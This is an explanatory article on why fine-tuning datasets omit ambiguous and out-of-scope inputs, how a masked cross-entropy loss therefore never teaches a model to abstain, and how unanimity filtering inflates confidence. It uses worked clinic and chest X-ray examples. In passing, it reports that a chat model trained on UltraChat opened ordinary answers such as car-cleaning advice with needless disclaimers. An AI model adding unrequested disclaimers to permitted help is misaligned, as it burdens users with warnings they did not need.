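# Teaching a model to abstain when its fine-tuning data omits ambiguous and out-of-scope inputs

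## Which inputs does fine-tuning data leave out?

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual way to adapt a machine-learning model to a particular job. A developer collects examples of the job done correctly and uses them to further train a model that has already learned from a very large body of text or images. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for a common training tool, calls this the simplest and most widespread method of fitting a language model to a dataset.

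When a question is too vague, falls outside the model's task, or requires knowledge the model lacks, a definite answer is a mistake or a guess. It is better to abstain, which means giving any output that withholds a definite answer, such as "I don't know", a clarifying question, or a handover to a person. Many fine-tuning datasets contain few or no examples of such cases, often because their builders deliberately removed them.

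### Rows, probabilities and the loss

A row is one training example, with an input and usually a target, which is the output that training pushes the model towards. One of Hugging Face's sample rows has the input "The sky is" and the target "blue". A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, so its targets are category names.

The model gives every permitted output a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A classifier with two categories might give 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other. A language model does the same over its whole vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words), once for each token of its reply. This arithmetic doesn't ensure that answers with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. That kind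 of agreement is called calibration, and a developer has to test for it.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. On a single row this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target, so a target at 0.9 costs 0.11, a target at 0.5 costs 0.69 and a target at 0.1 costs 2.30. Over a dataset of *N* rows the loss is an average:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}$$

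Here *x* is a row's input, *y* is its target, and *p* is the probability the model gives that target. The switch *m* is 1 for a valid row, meaning one whose label or answer the builders accepted, and 0 otherwise. If any switch is 0, this is a masked loss. For a language model, the log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. *CODEBLOCK* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, gives each token its own switch.

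### Three kinds of input that call for abstention

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, divides the reasons to abstain into problems with the query, problems with the model's knowledge, and conflicts with human values, as with a dangerous request. Refusing dangerous requests is a separate subject. A problem query is either ambiguous or out of scope, and dataset builders handle the two differently.

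An ambiguous input belongs to the task but has more than one reasonable answer on the information given. In natural language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) includes a pair in which a boat sinks in the Pacific in the first sentence and in the Atlantic in the second. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the right label is neutral if they describe different ones.

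*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how much of the disagreement among annotators comes from sentences like these. Nine crowdworkers saw the sentence "John and Anna are married", followed by "John and Anna are not a couple". Five chose neutral and four chose contradiction. When the first sentence made clear that the two are married to each other, all nine chose contradiction. Over all the ambiguous pairs in the experiment, agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.67 on Fleiss's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) once the workers saw reworded versions with a single meaning. Carelessness can't explain this increase, because it would have affected the reworded versions just as much.

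An input is out of scope if none of the task's permitted answers applies to it. If a program may only answer "urgent" or "routine", a question about a bill is out of scope. If a program must answer questions about a paragraph by copying a phrase from it, a question that no phrase in the paragraph answers is also out of scope.

An unfamiliar question has an answer that a given model has not learned, such as the year a particular village school opened. Another model may have learned it, so annotators cannot identify unfamiliar questions just by reading them. This makes such questions difficult to handle when building a dataset.

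*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain when they should, uses a finer division into six types. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) lists them as unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, underspecified context and underspecified intent. The two underspecified types are mostly ambiguous inputs in the sense above. A question with a false premise is usually out of scope, since no direct answer to it is correct.

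### How the rows go missing

The best-documented cause is disagreement among annotators. Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. For nearly 57,000 of them, the team collected four labels in addition to the one chosen by the pair's author, and accepted a "gold" label if at least three of the five agreed. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority and are marked "-" instead. They are still in the published files, but Bowman and colleagues excluded them from both training and evaluation as "unlikely to be helpful for the standard NLI classification task".

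Later papers kept this convention. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced a successor with more genres of text, uses the same dash and advises against including such pairs in standard evaluations. *Lost in Inference* (2024), a study of large language models, excludes them from both collections.

The two percent figure badly understates how much ambiguity there is in SNLI. Only 58.3% of the validated pairs had a unanimous label, so about 40% received a gold label even though at least one annotator disagreed. The other nine tenths of the corpus was never validated, and each of those pairs carries the label its author had in mind. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, cite an estimate that 20% of the examples across several datasets of this type are significantly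 ambiguous. Most of SNLI's ambiguous pairs therefore probably stayed in with a definite label, so a model trained on SNLI sees many ambiguous inputs but is never trained to identify them as ambiguous.

Stricter filtering rules remove more examples. Annotators for *MSciNLI* (2024), a collection of sentence pairs from scientific papers, could mark a pair "unclear", and about 3% of pairs ended without a consensus. The dataset also kept a pair for its test and development sets only if the majority label matched one that a program had assigned, which left 6,153 of 6,992 pairs. *Co-training for Low Resource Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2024) used the same kind of matching to select a training set and kept 2,187 of 2,496 pairs. Even data about abstention is filtered for agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) started with 2,858 supposedly unanswerable questions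 and removed the borderline cases by keeping only the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable.

Datasets can keep annotator disagreement instead of dropping it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of annotation practice, has a category for papers that keep all the votes as a distribution. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces a line of research based on the view that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the item.

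Fine-tuning data sometimes lacks examples labeled unanswerable because nobody wrote any. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read a Wikipedia paragraph, write up to five questions about it, and highlight each answer in the text. A worker who has to highlight an answer can't easily submit a question that has none. When other workers answered the development and test questions, 2.6% of the questions were marked unanswerable by at least one worker. Yet none of the 87,599 training rows in version 1.1 has "unanswerable" as its target.

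*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0 to add the unanswerable questions that the original SQuAD left out. The paper argues that if the paragraph always contains the answer, a model can pick the phrase that looks most related to the question without checking whether the paragraph supports it. Crowdworkers therefore wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraph could not answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The best system in the paper's experiments scored 85.8 out of 100 on the original test, but only 66.3 when trained and tested on the new data.

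Two other question sets, TriviaQA and NewsQA, initially included unanswerable questions as a by-product of how they were collected, but their builders excluded them from the final versions. In NewsQA, these made up 9.5% of the questions. Real users also ask unanswerable questions. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that annotators marked 14% of the real search queries in Natural Questions as bad questions.

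A label set can also exclude inputs by having no label for them. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts language models' refusals into categories. Its annotators had an "Unclear" label, which the researchers removed before training their classifier because it "does not signify a category". The removal was reasonable, but it meant that the classifier trained on no unclear refusals and had no output for one. Some builders do collect out-of-scope inputs deliberately, as in CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant.

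Other projects keep the uncertain row in the file but mask it out of the loss. Hugging Face's tool skips any position marked -100 when it computes the loss. Researchers have masked the "uncertain" labels in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, so that the other labels on the same image still count. Masking a whole row has the same effect on the formula above as deleting it, because the row adds nothing to either sum.

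Filters remove hedged replies from chat data. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, fine-tuned a small model on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model tended to open its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team fixed some faulty capitalisation, then filtered for helpfulness and to remove such replies, leaving about 200,000 dialogues. Hedging accounts for only part of that reduction. In *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023), a filter that searched for strings such as "As an AI ..." removed 1–2% of the samples.

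A filter that matches phrases can't distinguish an unnecessary disclaimer, such as one before advice on washing a car, from an appropriate one. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) applied similar patterns to the answers in a test set and kept 11,515 of 15,000 questions. According to the paper, the models had typically been right to decline the discarded questions.

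Prompt masking is a different practice, and harmless here. Chat models are normally trained with a loss that counts only the reply. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), for example, gives reply tokens a weight of 1 and input tokens a weight of 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to write the response and doesn't need to predict the user's question. The model still reads the prompt, and every row still has a reply that counts towards the loss. If that reply is "Which account do you mean?", training makes the model more likely to ask. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) also masks the text of incorrect replies, but it leaves unmasked a short closing tag that marks the reply as unverified, so the model still learns from those rows.

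### Why builders filter

Dataset builders have decent reasons for dropping contested rows. Bowman and Dahl want the labels in a test set to be reliably correct, and they note that labels can fail because an annotator is careless, the guidelines are unclear, or people legitimately read the example differently. For instance, people can disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Dropping every contested row takes little effort and deals with all three problems, but it removes legitimate disagreement along with the errors.

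Leaving out ambiguous questions also makes scoring simpler, because they have no single answer to verify. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose answers that are phrases from the paragraph partly because such answers are easier to evaluate than free text. A program can compare two phrases, but grading a clarifying question takes more judgement, and someone first has to decide how much credit a good one should get. Current work on language models shows the same preference for answers that are easy to check. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set of 871,000 samples and puts answer verifiability first among the qualities that its data pipeline emphasises.

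### The clinic example

A hypothetical clinic wants a classifier that sorts incoming messages into "urgent" and "routine". Three annotators label 1,000 messages.

| Outcome | Messages | Example | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree on a label | 800 | "I have chest pain and my left arm is numb" | 1 |
| The annotators split | 120 | "My stitches look a bit red today" | 0 |
| Out of scope | 80 | "Why did you bill me twice?" | 0 |

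Only the 800 messages are used to compute the loss. Three annotators choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so the clinic requires all three to agree, which is a stricter rule than SNLI's. A majority rule would also have let in the 120 split messages, and the message about red stitches would count as plainly "routine" if two of the three annotators thought so.

The split rate of 13% among the 920 in-scope messages is realistic. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), three annotators split on 16.1% of the Yoruba texts they judged for sarcasm. If the clinic's future messages resemble the sample, one in five will be of a kind that the training data left out.

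The table has no separate row for messages that are unfamiliar to the model. For example, a patient might write that she has taken a double dose of a rare medicine. All three annotators know the drug and mark the message urgent, though the model has rarely seen its name. The message is one of the 800 and has a correct target, but nothing shows that the model is guessing.

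## Why can't a loss over labelled rows teach a model to abstain?

The clinic could give its classifier a third output, "abstain", which sends a message to a nurse. But if the clinic still trains only on the 800 messages with a unanimous label, nothing in the loss makes the model more likely to abstain on a billing question, and training on each of those messages lowers the score of "abstain".

The masked loss averages over only the valid rows, so the clinic's 120 split messages and 80 out-of-scope messages don't affect it.

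### Two models can have the same loss

Two trained models could give the same probabilities on all 800 messages and still differ on a billing question. When a patient writes "Why did you bill me twice?", model A might give 0.95 to "abstain" and model B 0.95 to "routine". The clinic would want model A. But the loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the correct labels of the 800 messages, so A and B have the same loss, and minimising it doesn't favour A. A test set built under the same unanimity rule wouldn't reveal the difference either, because it would contain no billing questions.

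The argument assumes that a model can fit the valid rows in more than one way, which is normal for large neural networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions satisfy every equation. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. To look for this, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests got different results on stress tests, which use specially designed inputs.

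*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives a simpler example, using photographs of birds and cars. If the training photos show birds in natural settings and cars in cities, a model can get the labels right by recognising either the object or the background. The two strategies give different answers only on something like a photo of a bird in a street. Teney and his co-authors conclude that the training objective doesn't constrain a model outside the training distribution, so the developer has to add assumptions or more varied data. Neither paper tests abstention, but the training objective leaves the response to a billing question unconstrained in the same way.

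The exception is a dropped message that is word for word the same as a valid one. Any model will treat the two alike, so the loss on the valid copy affects both, and that loss is lower when the model gives a definite answer. This could easily happen with short, vague messages that different annotators read differently.

### What one row does to the "abstain" output

Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the gradient gives the direction of each step. For each of the model's scores, the gradient states how fast the loss would rise if that score went up slightly. Gradient descent moves the scores the opposite way. (Strictly, it adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that produce the scores, and the scores move as a result. The difference matters for inputs outside the training data.)

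Write *z* with a subscript for the score of each output, which machine-learning papers call a logit. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, so the loss on a row with target *y* is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term has a slope of −1 for the target's score and 0 for every other score. The slope of the second term with respect to the score of output *k* is *e* to the power of that score, divided by the sum, which is just the softmax probability of *k*. Adding the two slopes gives

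$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

where *t* is 1 for the target and 0 for every other output. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on how training on one example changes a network's other predictions, derives the same result and describes it as a force that pulls the current prediction towards the target.

Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "urgent", 0.3 to "routine" and 0.1 to "abstain". The last column below shows the probabilities after one descent step of size 1 applied directly to the scores, a much bigger step than real training would take.

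| Row | Gradient for urgent, routine, abstain | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with target "urgent" | (−0.4, +0.3, +0.1) | (0.741, 0.184, 0.075) |
| Dropped or masked | (0, 0, 0) | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |
| Abstention target | (+0.6, +0.3, −0.9) | (0.413, 0.279, 0.308) |

On the valid row, the gradient for "abstain" is +0.1, so descent lowers its score. The same would happen if the label were "routine", because "abstain" still wouldn't be the target. The dropped row has no effect because its loss, and therefore its gradient, is multiplied by zero. *CrossEntropyLoss*, the manual page for this loss in the PyTorch software library, confirms that an ignored target "does not contribute to the input gradient". Only the row with an abstention target raises the score of "abstain".

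A step that lowers the score of "abstain" can still raise its probability. Suppose the model gives an urgent message probabilities of 0.05 for "urgent", 0.90 for "routine" and 0.05 for "abstain". After one step of the same size, "abstain" rises to about 0.09, because the score of "routine" has fallen much further. But as the model learns the row, "urgent" approaches 1 and the other two probabilities approach 0. A model that kept "abstain" at 0.1 on every valid message would have a loss of at least 0.105 (minus the logarithm of 0.9), and it could always lower this loss by shifting probability from "abstain" to the correct label.

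The downward push on "abstain" equals its current probability, so a valid row hardly changes it at 0.001 but pushes it down strongly at 0.7. This is a problem for unfamiliar inputs like the message about a double dose of a rare medicine, which is a valid row with the target "urgent". If the model initially gave "abstain" a high probability because it had rarely seen the drug's name, this row would push "abstain" down much harder than an ordinary message about chest pain would.

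### Classifiers with no "abstain" output

The clinic's original classifier had only two outputs. Their probabilities added up to 1 on every input, even a billing question or a string of random letters, so one of them always got at least 0.5. The closest such a model can come to abstaining is to give each output 0.5, and the masked loss has no term that would train it to do this on the out-of-scope messages.

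*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compares masking with a third output. The team trained networks to estimate the probability of 14 observations from chest X-rays, using labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. The program marked some observations as uncertain. In one version of the training, the team masked these labels, and in another, they gave each observation an "uncertain" output and made that the target. By the gradient formula, an uncertain label has no effect in the masked version and raises the "uncertain" score in the other.

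Irvin and his co-authors compare masking to the statistical practice of deleting every case with a missing value. This can bias the result if the values aren't missing at random, and uncertain X-rays aren't a random sample. For consolidation (a lung region filled with fluid or other material), uncertain labels were almost twice as common as positive ones, at 12.78% against 6.78%.

The comparison doesn't show whether the "uncertain" target taught the network to recognise uncertain cases, because the team discarded that output at test time. They rescaled the other two outputs to add up to 1 and measured how well the network ranked positive X-rays above negative ones. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an enlarged heart, the version with an "uncertain" output scored 0.854 and the masked version scored 0.828, with overlapping confidence intervals.

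### Language models

A language model can already write "I don't know", so it doesn't need an extra output for abstaining. Ren shows that the same gap between prediction and target drives learning at each token of the target reply, but over the whole vocabulary. If the target reply begins with "Paris", a training step raises the score of "Paris" at the first position and lowers the score of every other token there, including the "I" that would begin "I don't know".

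The opening matters because the model writes the rest of the reply to fit it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing excessive refusals, applies a learning equation of this kind to the first token alone. It cites earlier work finding that this token largely determines a model's safety tendencies. That finding concerns safety, but it's plausible that the first few words also determine whether a model admits ignorance.

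The opening tokens are only a rough equivalent of an "abstain" output. Many ordinary answers begin with "I", as in "I would call the airline first", and a row like that raises the score of "I" at the first position but lowers the score of "don't" at the second. A model can also decline in many wordings, each with its own small probability for a training step to reduce. Even so, if no target reply abstains, every row pushes the model towards a definite answer.

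### Why more training or different weights don't help

Another epoch (a further pass over the same data) repeats the same kinds of gradient. A dropped row still contributes zero gradient after a hundred epochs, while the valid rows keep lowering the probability of "abstain" as long as it is above zero.

Collecting more valid rows has a similar effect. If the clinic labelled 10,000 messages and kept the 8,000 with a unanimous label, the classifier would probably get better at telling urgent messages from routine ones. But "abstain" would still be the wrong answer on every row, and there would be ten times as many rows.

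Raising the class weight of "abstain" doesn't help. Class weights make some categories count more heavily in the loss, usually because they are rare, but PyTorch applies the weight of each row's target. Since "abstain" is never the target, a developer could set its weight to a million without changing the loss. Raising the weight of "urgent" to 2 would double the gradient in the worked example to (−0.8, +0.6, +0.2), which pushes "abstain" down harder.

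Some programs divide the summed loss by the number of valid rows and others by the total number of rows, but this choice doesn't change the direction of training. For the clinic, dividing by 800 instead of 1,000 makes every nonzero gradient 1.25 times as large and leaves zero gradients at zero.

Label smoothing gives "abstain" a small share of the target by mixing each target with an even spread over all outputs. With three outputs and a smoothing value of 0.1, a target of "urgent" becomes 0.933 for "urgent" and 0.033 for each of the others. In the worked example, the gradient for "abstain" is then about +0.067, so training still lowers its score until its probability reaches 0.033. But that share is the same on every valid row, so it contains no information about when to abstain.

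In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared changing the weight of rows with changing their targets. For four open-weight language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they estimated which fine-tuning rows most increased or decreased abstention. They then intervened on 2.5% of the data and retrained each model from the same starting point, with the rows in the same order.

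Doubling the weight of the selected rows, or deleting them, had unstable effects on how often the models declined unanswerable questions. Sometimes the change went the wrong way, and other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern. Replacing the replies in those rows with abstentions, without changing the prompts, consistently made the models decline more often. Doing this to randomly chosen rows had a smaller effect. One of the selected prompts asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and its original target was a fluent comparison, which no positive weight can turn into "I don't know".

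The fine-tuning data already contained some abstentions, so this wasn't a pure test of the masked-loss argument. In one row, the target reply declined to give a Social Security number for Alice from Wonderland. According to the gradient formula, doubling the weight of such a row should make its abstaining reply more likely. The unreliable results may mean that a few abstentions, even with doubled weight, have too little effect to show up in a model's general behaviour.

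### What generalisation can supply

It would be a mistake to conclude that training leaves a model's behaviour on dropped rows unchanged. All inputs pass through the same weights, so a step that changes the response to one message can change the response to others. Ren gives a formula for the effect of one training step on row *u* on the log probabilities for some other input *o*:

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

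Here *η* is the step size and *G* is the gradient from the worked example, the prediction on row *u* minus its target. *K* measures how similarly the network treats the two inputs, and *A* adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1. If row *u* is masked, *G* is zero and the row has no effect. But a masked row can still be the *o* in this formula, so every valid row can affect the model's prediction on it.

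For example, after a single training step on an image of a handwritten "4", Ren's network also gave more probability to the label "4" on an image of a "9", because the two shapes are similar. Its prediction for an image of a "0" hardly changed. Similarly, a step on an urgent message about an infected wound would probably make the clinic's model more likely to label a message about red stitches urgent. It would probably also make "abstain" less likely for that message, though this isn't certain, because *K* is a matrix and can mix the effects on different outputs.

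In Ren's analysis, two forces act on a network's prediction for a training example, one from similar examples and one from the example's own label. When the label was wrong, the prediction first moved towards the answer that similar examples suggested and only later towards the label. A dropped row has no label, so the model's response to it depends entirely on similar examples and on what the model had learned before.

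Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that the targets on unfamiliar rows strongly influence how a model handles new unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. When every row had the correct answer as its target, the fine-tuned model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar rows had "I don't know" as their target, the model increasingly said "I don't know" instead. This behaviour generalised to test questions outside the training data, but the model had learned it from abstention targets.

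In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, when the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached an even spread. When those answers were half B and half C, its predictions approached the same split. Kang's team explains this as an informed blind guess. A model that can't work out the answers to unfamiliar rows can still lower its loss by learning what kinds of answer tend to go with them.

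These experiments suggest that training on unfamiliar rows labelled with definite answers can teach a model to guess. They don't show what happens when a developer drops those rows altogether, because every row in the experiments was valid.

A model can sometimes learn to abstain correctly through generalisation, without any abstention targets. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) treats detecting new kinds of input as roughly equivalent to learning a category whose examples have been filtered out of the training data. It proves that this is possible under some assumptions about the data distribution and impossible under others. The masked loss doesn't ensure that the favourable assumptions hold.

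The argument therefore applies only to training on valid rows with this loss, and a developer can get abstention by other means. A separate program can withhold any answer whose probability falls below a threshold. This needs no abstention target, but it only works if the model is less confident on the inputs it shouldn't answer. The developer can also replace the loss with one that penalises a wrong answer more than an abstention. A model can then do better by abstaining when it is unlikely to find the correct answer, even on a row that has one.

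Language models may also have learned to abstain before a given round of fine-tuning. *AbstentionBench* followed a Llama 3.1 model through successive training stages and found that it generally became better at declining unanswerable questions during supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that followed. This is compatible with the gradient argument, because chat data can contain replies that decline or hedge, as UltraChat did before filtering, and each of those replies is an abstention target. If a later dataset contains only definite answers, the model may still abstain on inputs unlike those in it, but the masked loss has no term that preserves this behaviour.

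## What does dropping ambiguous rows do to a model's confidence?

The clinic might hope to use a confidence threshold instead of writing abstention targets. It would train the model on its 800 unanimous messages, and a nurse would read any message where the model's confidence fell below the threshold.

But dropping the disputed messages makes the model more confident about similar messages, and a nurse should read those. The size of this effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions.

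### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad errors are compared with abstentions. Chow (1957) designed a system for recognising printed characters by giving separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then set out the best way to trade errors against rejections, now known as Chow's rule.

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs *c*. If the most likely label has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, so the model should abstain whenever

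$$p < 1 - c$$

If a nurse's time on one message costs a fifth as much as a wrongly sorted message, *c* is 0.2 and the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value to point out that the exact probability doesn't matter. The model should answer at either 0.88 or 0.96, so an error in the probability does harm only if it moves the probability across the threshold.

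The same rule can take the form of a score. Give +1 for a right answer, −*k* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

This is the break-even confidence, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.8 for 4 and 0.9 for 9. The two forms agree when *c* equals 1/(1 + *k*), so the clinic's *c* of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of 4. Here, *c* and *k* only set a threshold after training and don't change the loss.

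A clinic would surely rather mistake a routine message for an urgent one than the reverse. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the abstention rule in a form that can weight these errors differently. The model abstains when the expected loss from answering is at least *c*. Suppose calling an urgent message "routine" has a loss of 5 instead of 1. If a message has a 5% chance of being urgent, answering "routine" has an expected loss of 0.25, so the model should abstain if *c* is 0.25 or less, even though it is 95% sure.

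All of this treats *p* as the real chance of being right, but a softmax output only estimates it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the estimates contain errors. The estimates also have to be accurate for the messages patients actually send, including the kinds the clinic dropped.

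### What a unanimity filter does to the probabilities

Suppose 70% of qualified annotators would call a message like "My stitches look a bit red today" urgent and 30% would call it routine. If the clinic collected one label for each of many such messages, about 70% of the labels would be "urgent". A model trained on all of them would give "urgent" a probability of about 0.70, because the upward and downward pushes on a score balance when the output's probability matches its share of the labels. Since 0.70 is below the 0.8 threshold, the message would go to a nurse.

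The clinic instead collects three labels per message and keeps only the messages on which all three agree. All three annotators say "urgent" with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and "routine" with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. They split on the other 63% of these messages, which the clinic drops. Among the messages it keeps, the share labelled "urgent" is 0.343 divided by 0.370, or 0.927. A model trained on those messages learns to assign "urgent" a probability of 0.927 and answers rather than abstaining.

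With *n* annotators, the share becomes

$$\frac{p^n}{p^n + (1-p)^n}$$

| Annotators who would say "urgent" | Messages kept with three annotators | Confidence after filtering, three annotators | Confidence after filtering, five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 28% | 0.771 | 0.884 |
| 70% | 37% | 0.927 | 0.986 |
| 80% | 52% | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.999 | above 0.999 |

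Having more annotators label each message makes the problem worse, though it looks like better quality control. With three per message, the filtered model answers whenever more than about 61% of annotators would agree, and with five, whenever more than about 57% would. The model should answer only when agreement is above 80%. At 70% agreement, a randomly chosen annotator would disagree three times in ten, so answering has an average loss of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for referring the message to a nurse.

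Some ambiguous messages remain in the training data because three annotators happened to give them the same label. Among messages that 70% of annotators would label the same way, more than a third survive this filter, and nothing marks them as ambiguous.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The annotators vote independently, each with the same probability. If they tend to make the same choice for the same message, the filter drops fewer messages and distorts the labels less. In the extreme case where they always agree with one another, it drops nothing and the share stays at 70%.
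- The model can't tell the messages that survived from the ones that didn't. If some feature of the wording predicts when annotators will agree, the model can learn different probabilities for the two groups.
- The model learns the label frequencies accurately. A large network trained on a few hundred rows may be overconfident for other reasons.
- The disagreement is real ambiguity. If every one of these messages is in fact urgent and each annotator makes a mistake 30% of the time, then 0.927 is closer to the truth than 0.70, and the filter has improved the model.

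The last assumption matters most. The calculation applies when annotators disagree because a message has more than one reasonable reading. Bowman and Dahl's case for discarding contested examples is strongest when the disagreement comes from careless work. The votes alone don't show which cause applies, so a developer has to read the messages to find out.

### Missing not at random

Losing data doesn't have to bias a model. If a computer fault deleted a tenth of the clinic's messages at random, the rest would still be 70% "urgent", and the model would have less to learn from. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random". Dropping all weekend messages would also leave the labels on weekday messages unchanged, because the votes don't affect which messages are dropped.

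A unanimity rule keeps a message only when all three annotators give it the same label. Suppose each annotator independently has a 70% chance of labeling a message "urgent" and a 30% chance of labeling it "routine". One annotator's "urgent" label survives if both colleagues also say "urgent", which has a probability of 0.49. A "routine" label survives if both colleagues say "routine", which has a probability of 0.09. The filter is therefore more than five times as likely to keep an "urgent" label as a "routine" one on such a message. Data are missing not at random when the chance of losing a value depends on the value itself, and the surviving labels are then biased however many there are.

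### Masked labels in chest X-rays

The CheXpert study has real labels of this kind. For each X-ray, Irvin and colleagues wrote the masked loss as

$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{o} \mathbb{1}[y_o \neq u]\,\big(y_o \log p_o + (1 - y_o)\log(1 - p_o)\big)$$

The sum runs over the 14 observations *o*, *p* is the network's probability that the observation is present, and the label *y* is 1 for present, 0 for absent and *u* for uncertain. The factor in front works like the switch *m* in the general masked loss, but it applies to each label instead of each row.

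The team compared masking with four other ways of handling uncertain labels: turning them all into negatives, turning them all into positives, replacing each with the probability predicted by a network trained with masking ("self-training"), and making "uncertain" its own category. The scores below are AUROC, the same ranking measure as before.

| Policy for uncertain labels | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation | Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) |
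|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| All negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| All positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Self-training | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Own category | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

Masking never scored highest, but most of the differences are small and the validation set had only 200 studies. For atelectasis, the 95% interval is 0.759 to 0.877 with masking and 0.806 to 0.910 with all uncertain labels made positive. These intervals overlap, as do those for cardiomegaly. Because every network scored the same 200 studies, the team could use a paired test, which detects smaller differences than comparing separate intervals does. For cardiomegaly, giving "uncertain" its own category was significantly better than masking (p < 0.01). For atelectasis, making all uncertain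 labels positive was significantly better than making them all negative (p = 0.03). On the other three observations, the best policy wasn't significantly better than the worst.

Irvin and colleagues offer explanations that fit data missing not at random. Many uncertain labels for cardiomegaly came from borderline cases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", so masking removed the examples that are hardest to classify. Radiologists who wrote "possible atelectasis" seem to have meant that atelectasis was likely, which would make the masked labels mostly positive. Reports often mentioned "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the program marked both as uncertain. Radiologists who reviewed such X-rays for the validation set often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation wasn't. This would explain why "all positive" was the best policy for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation.

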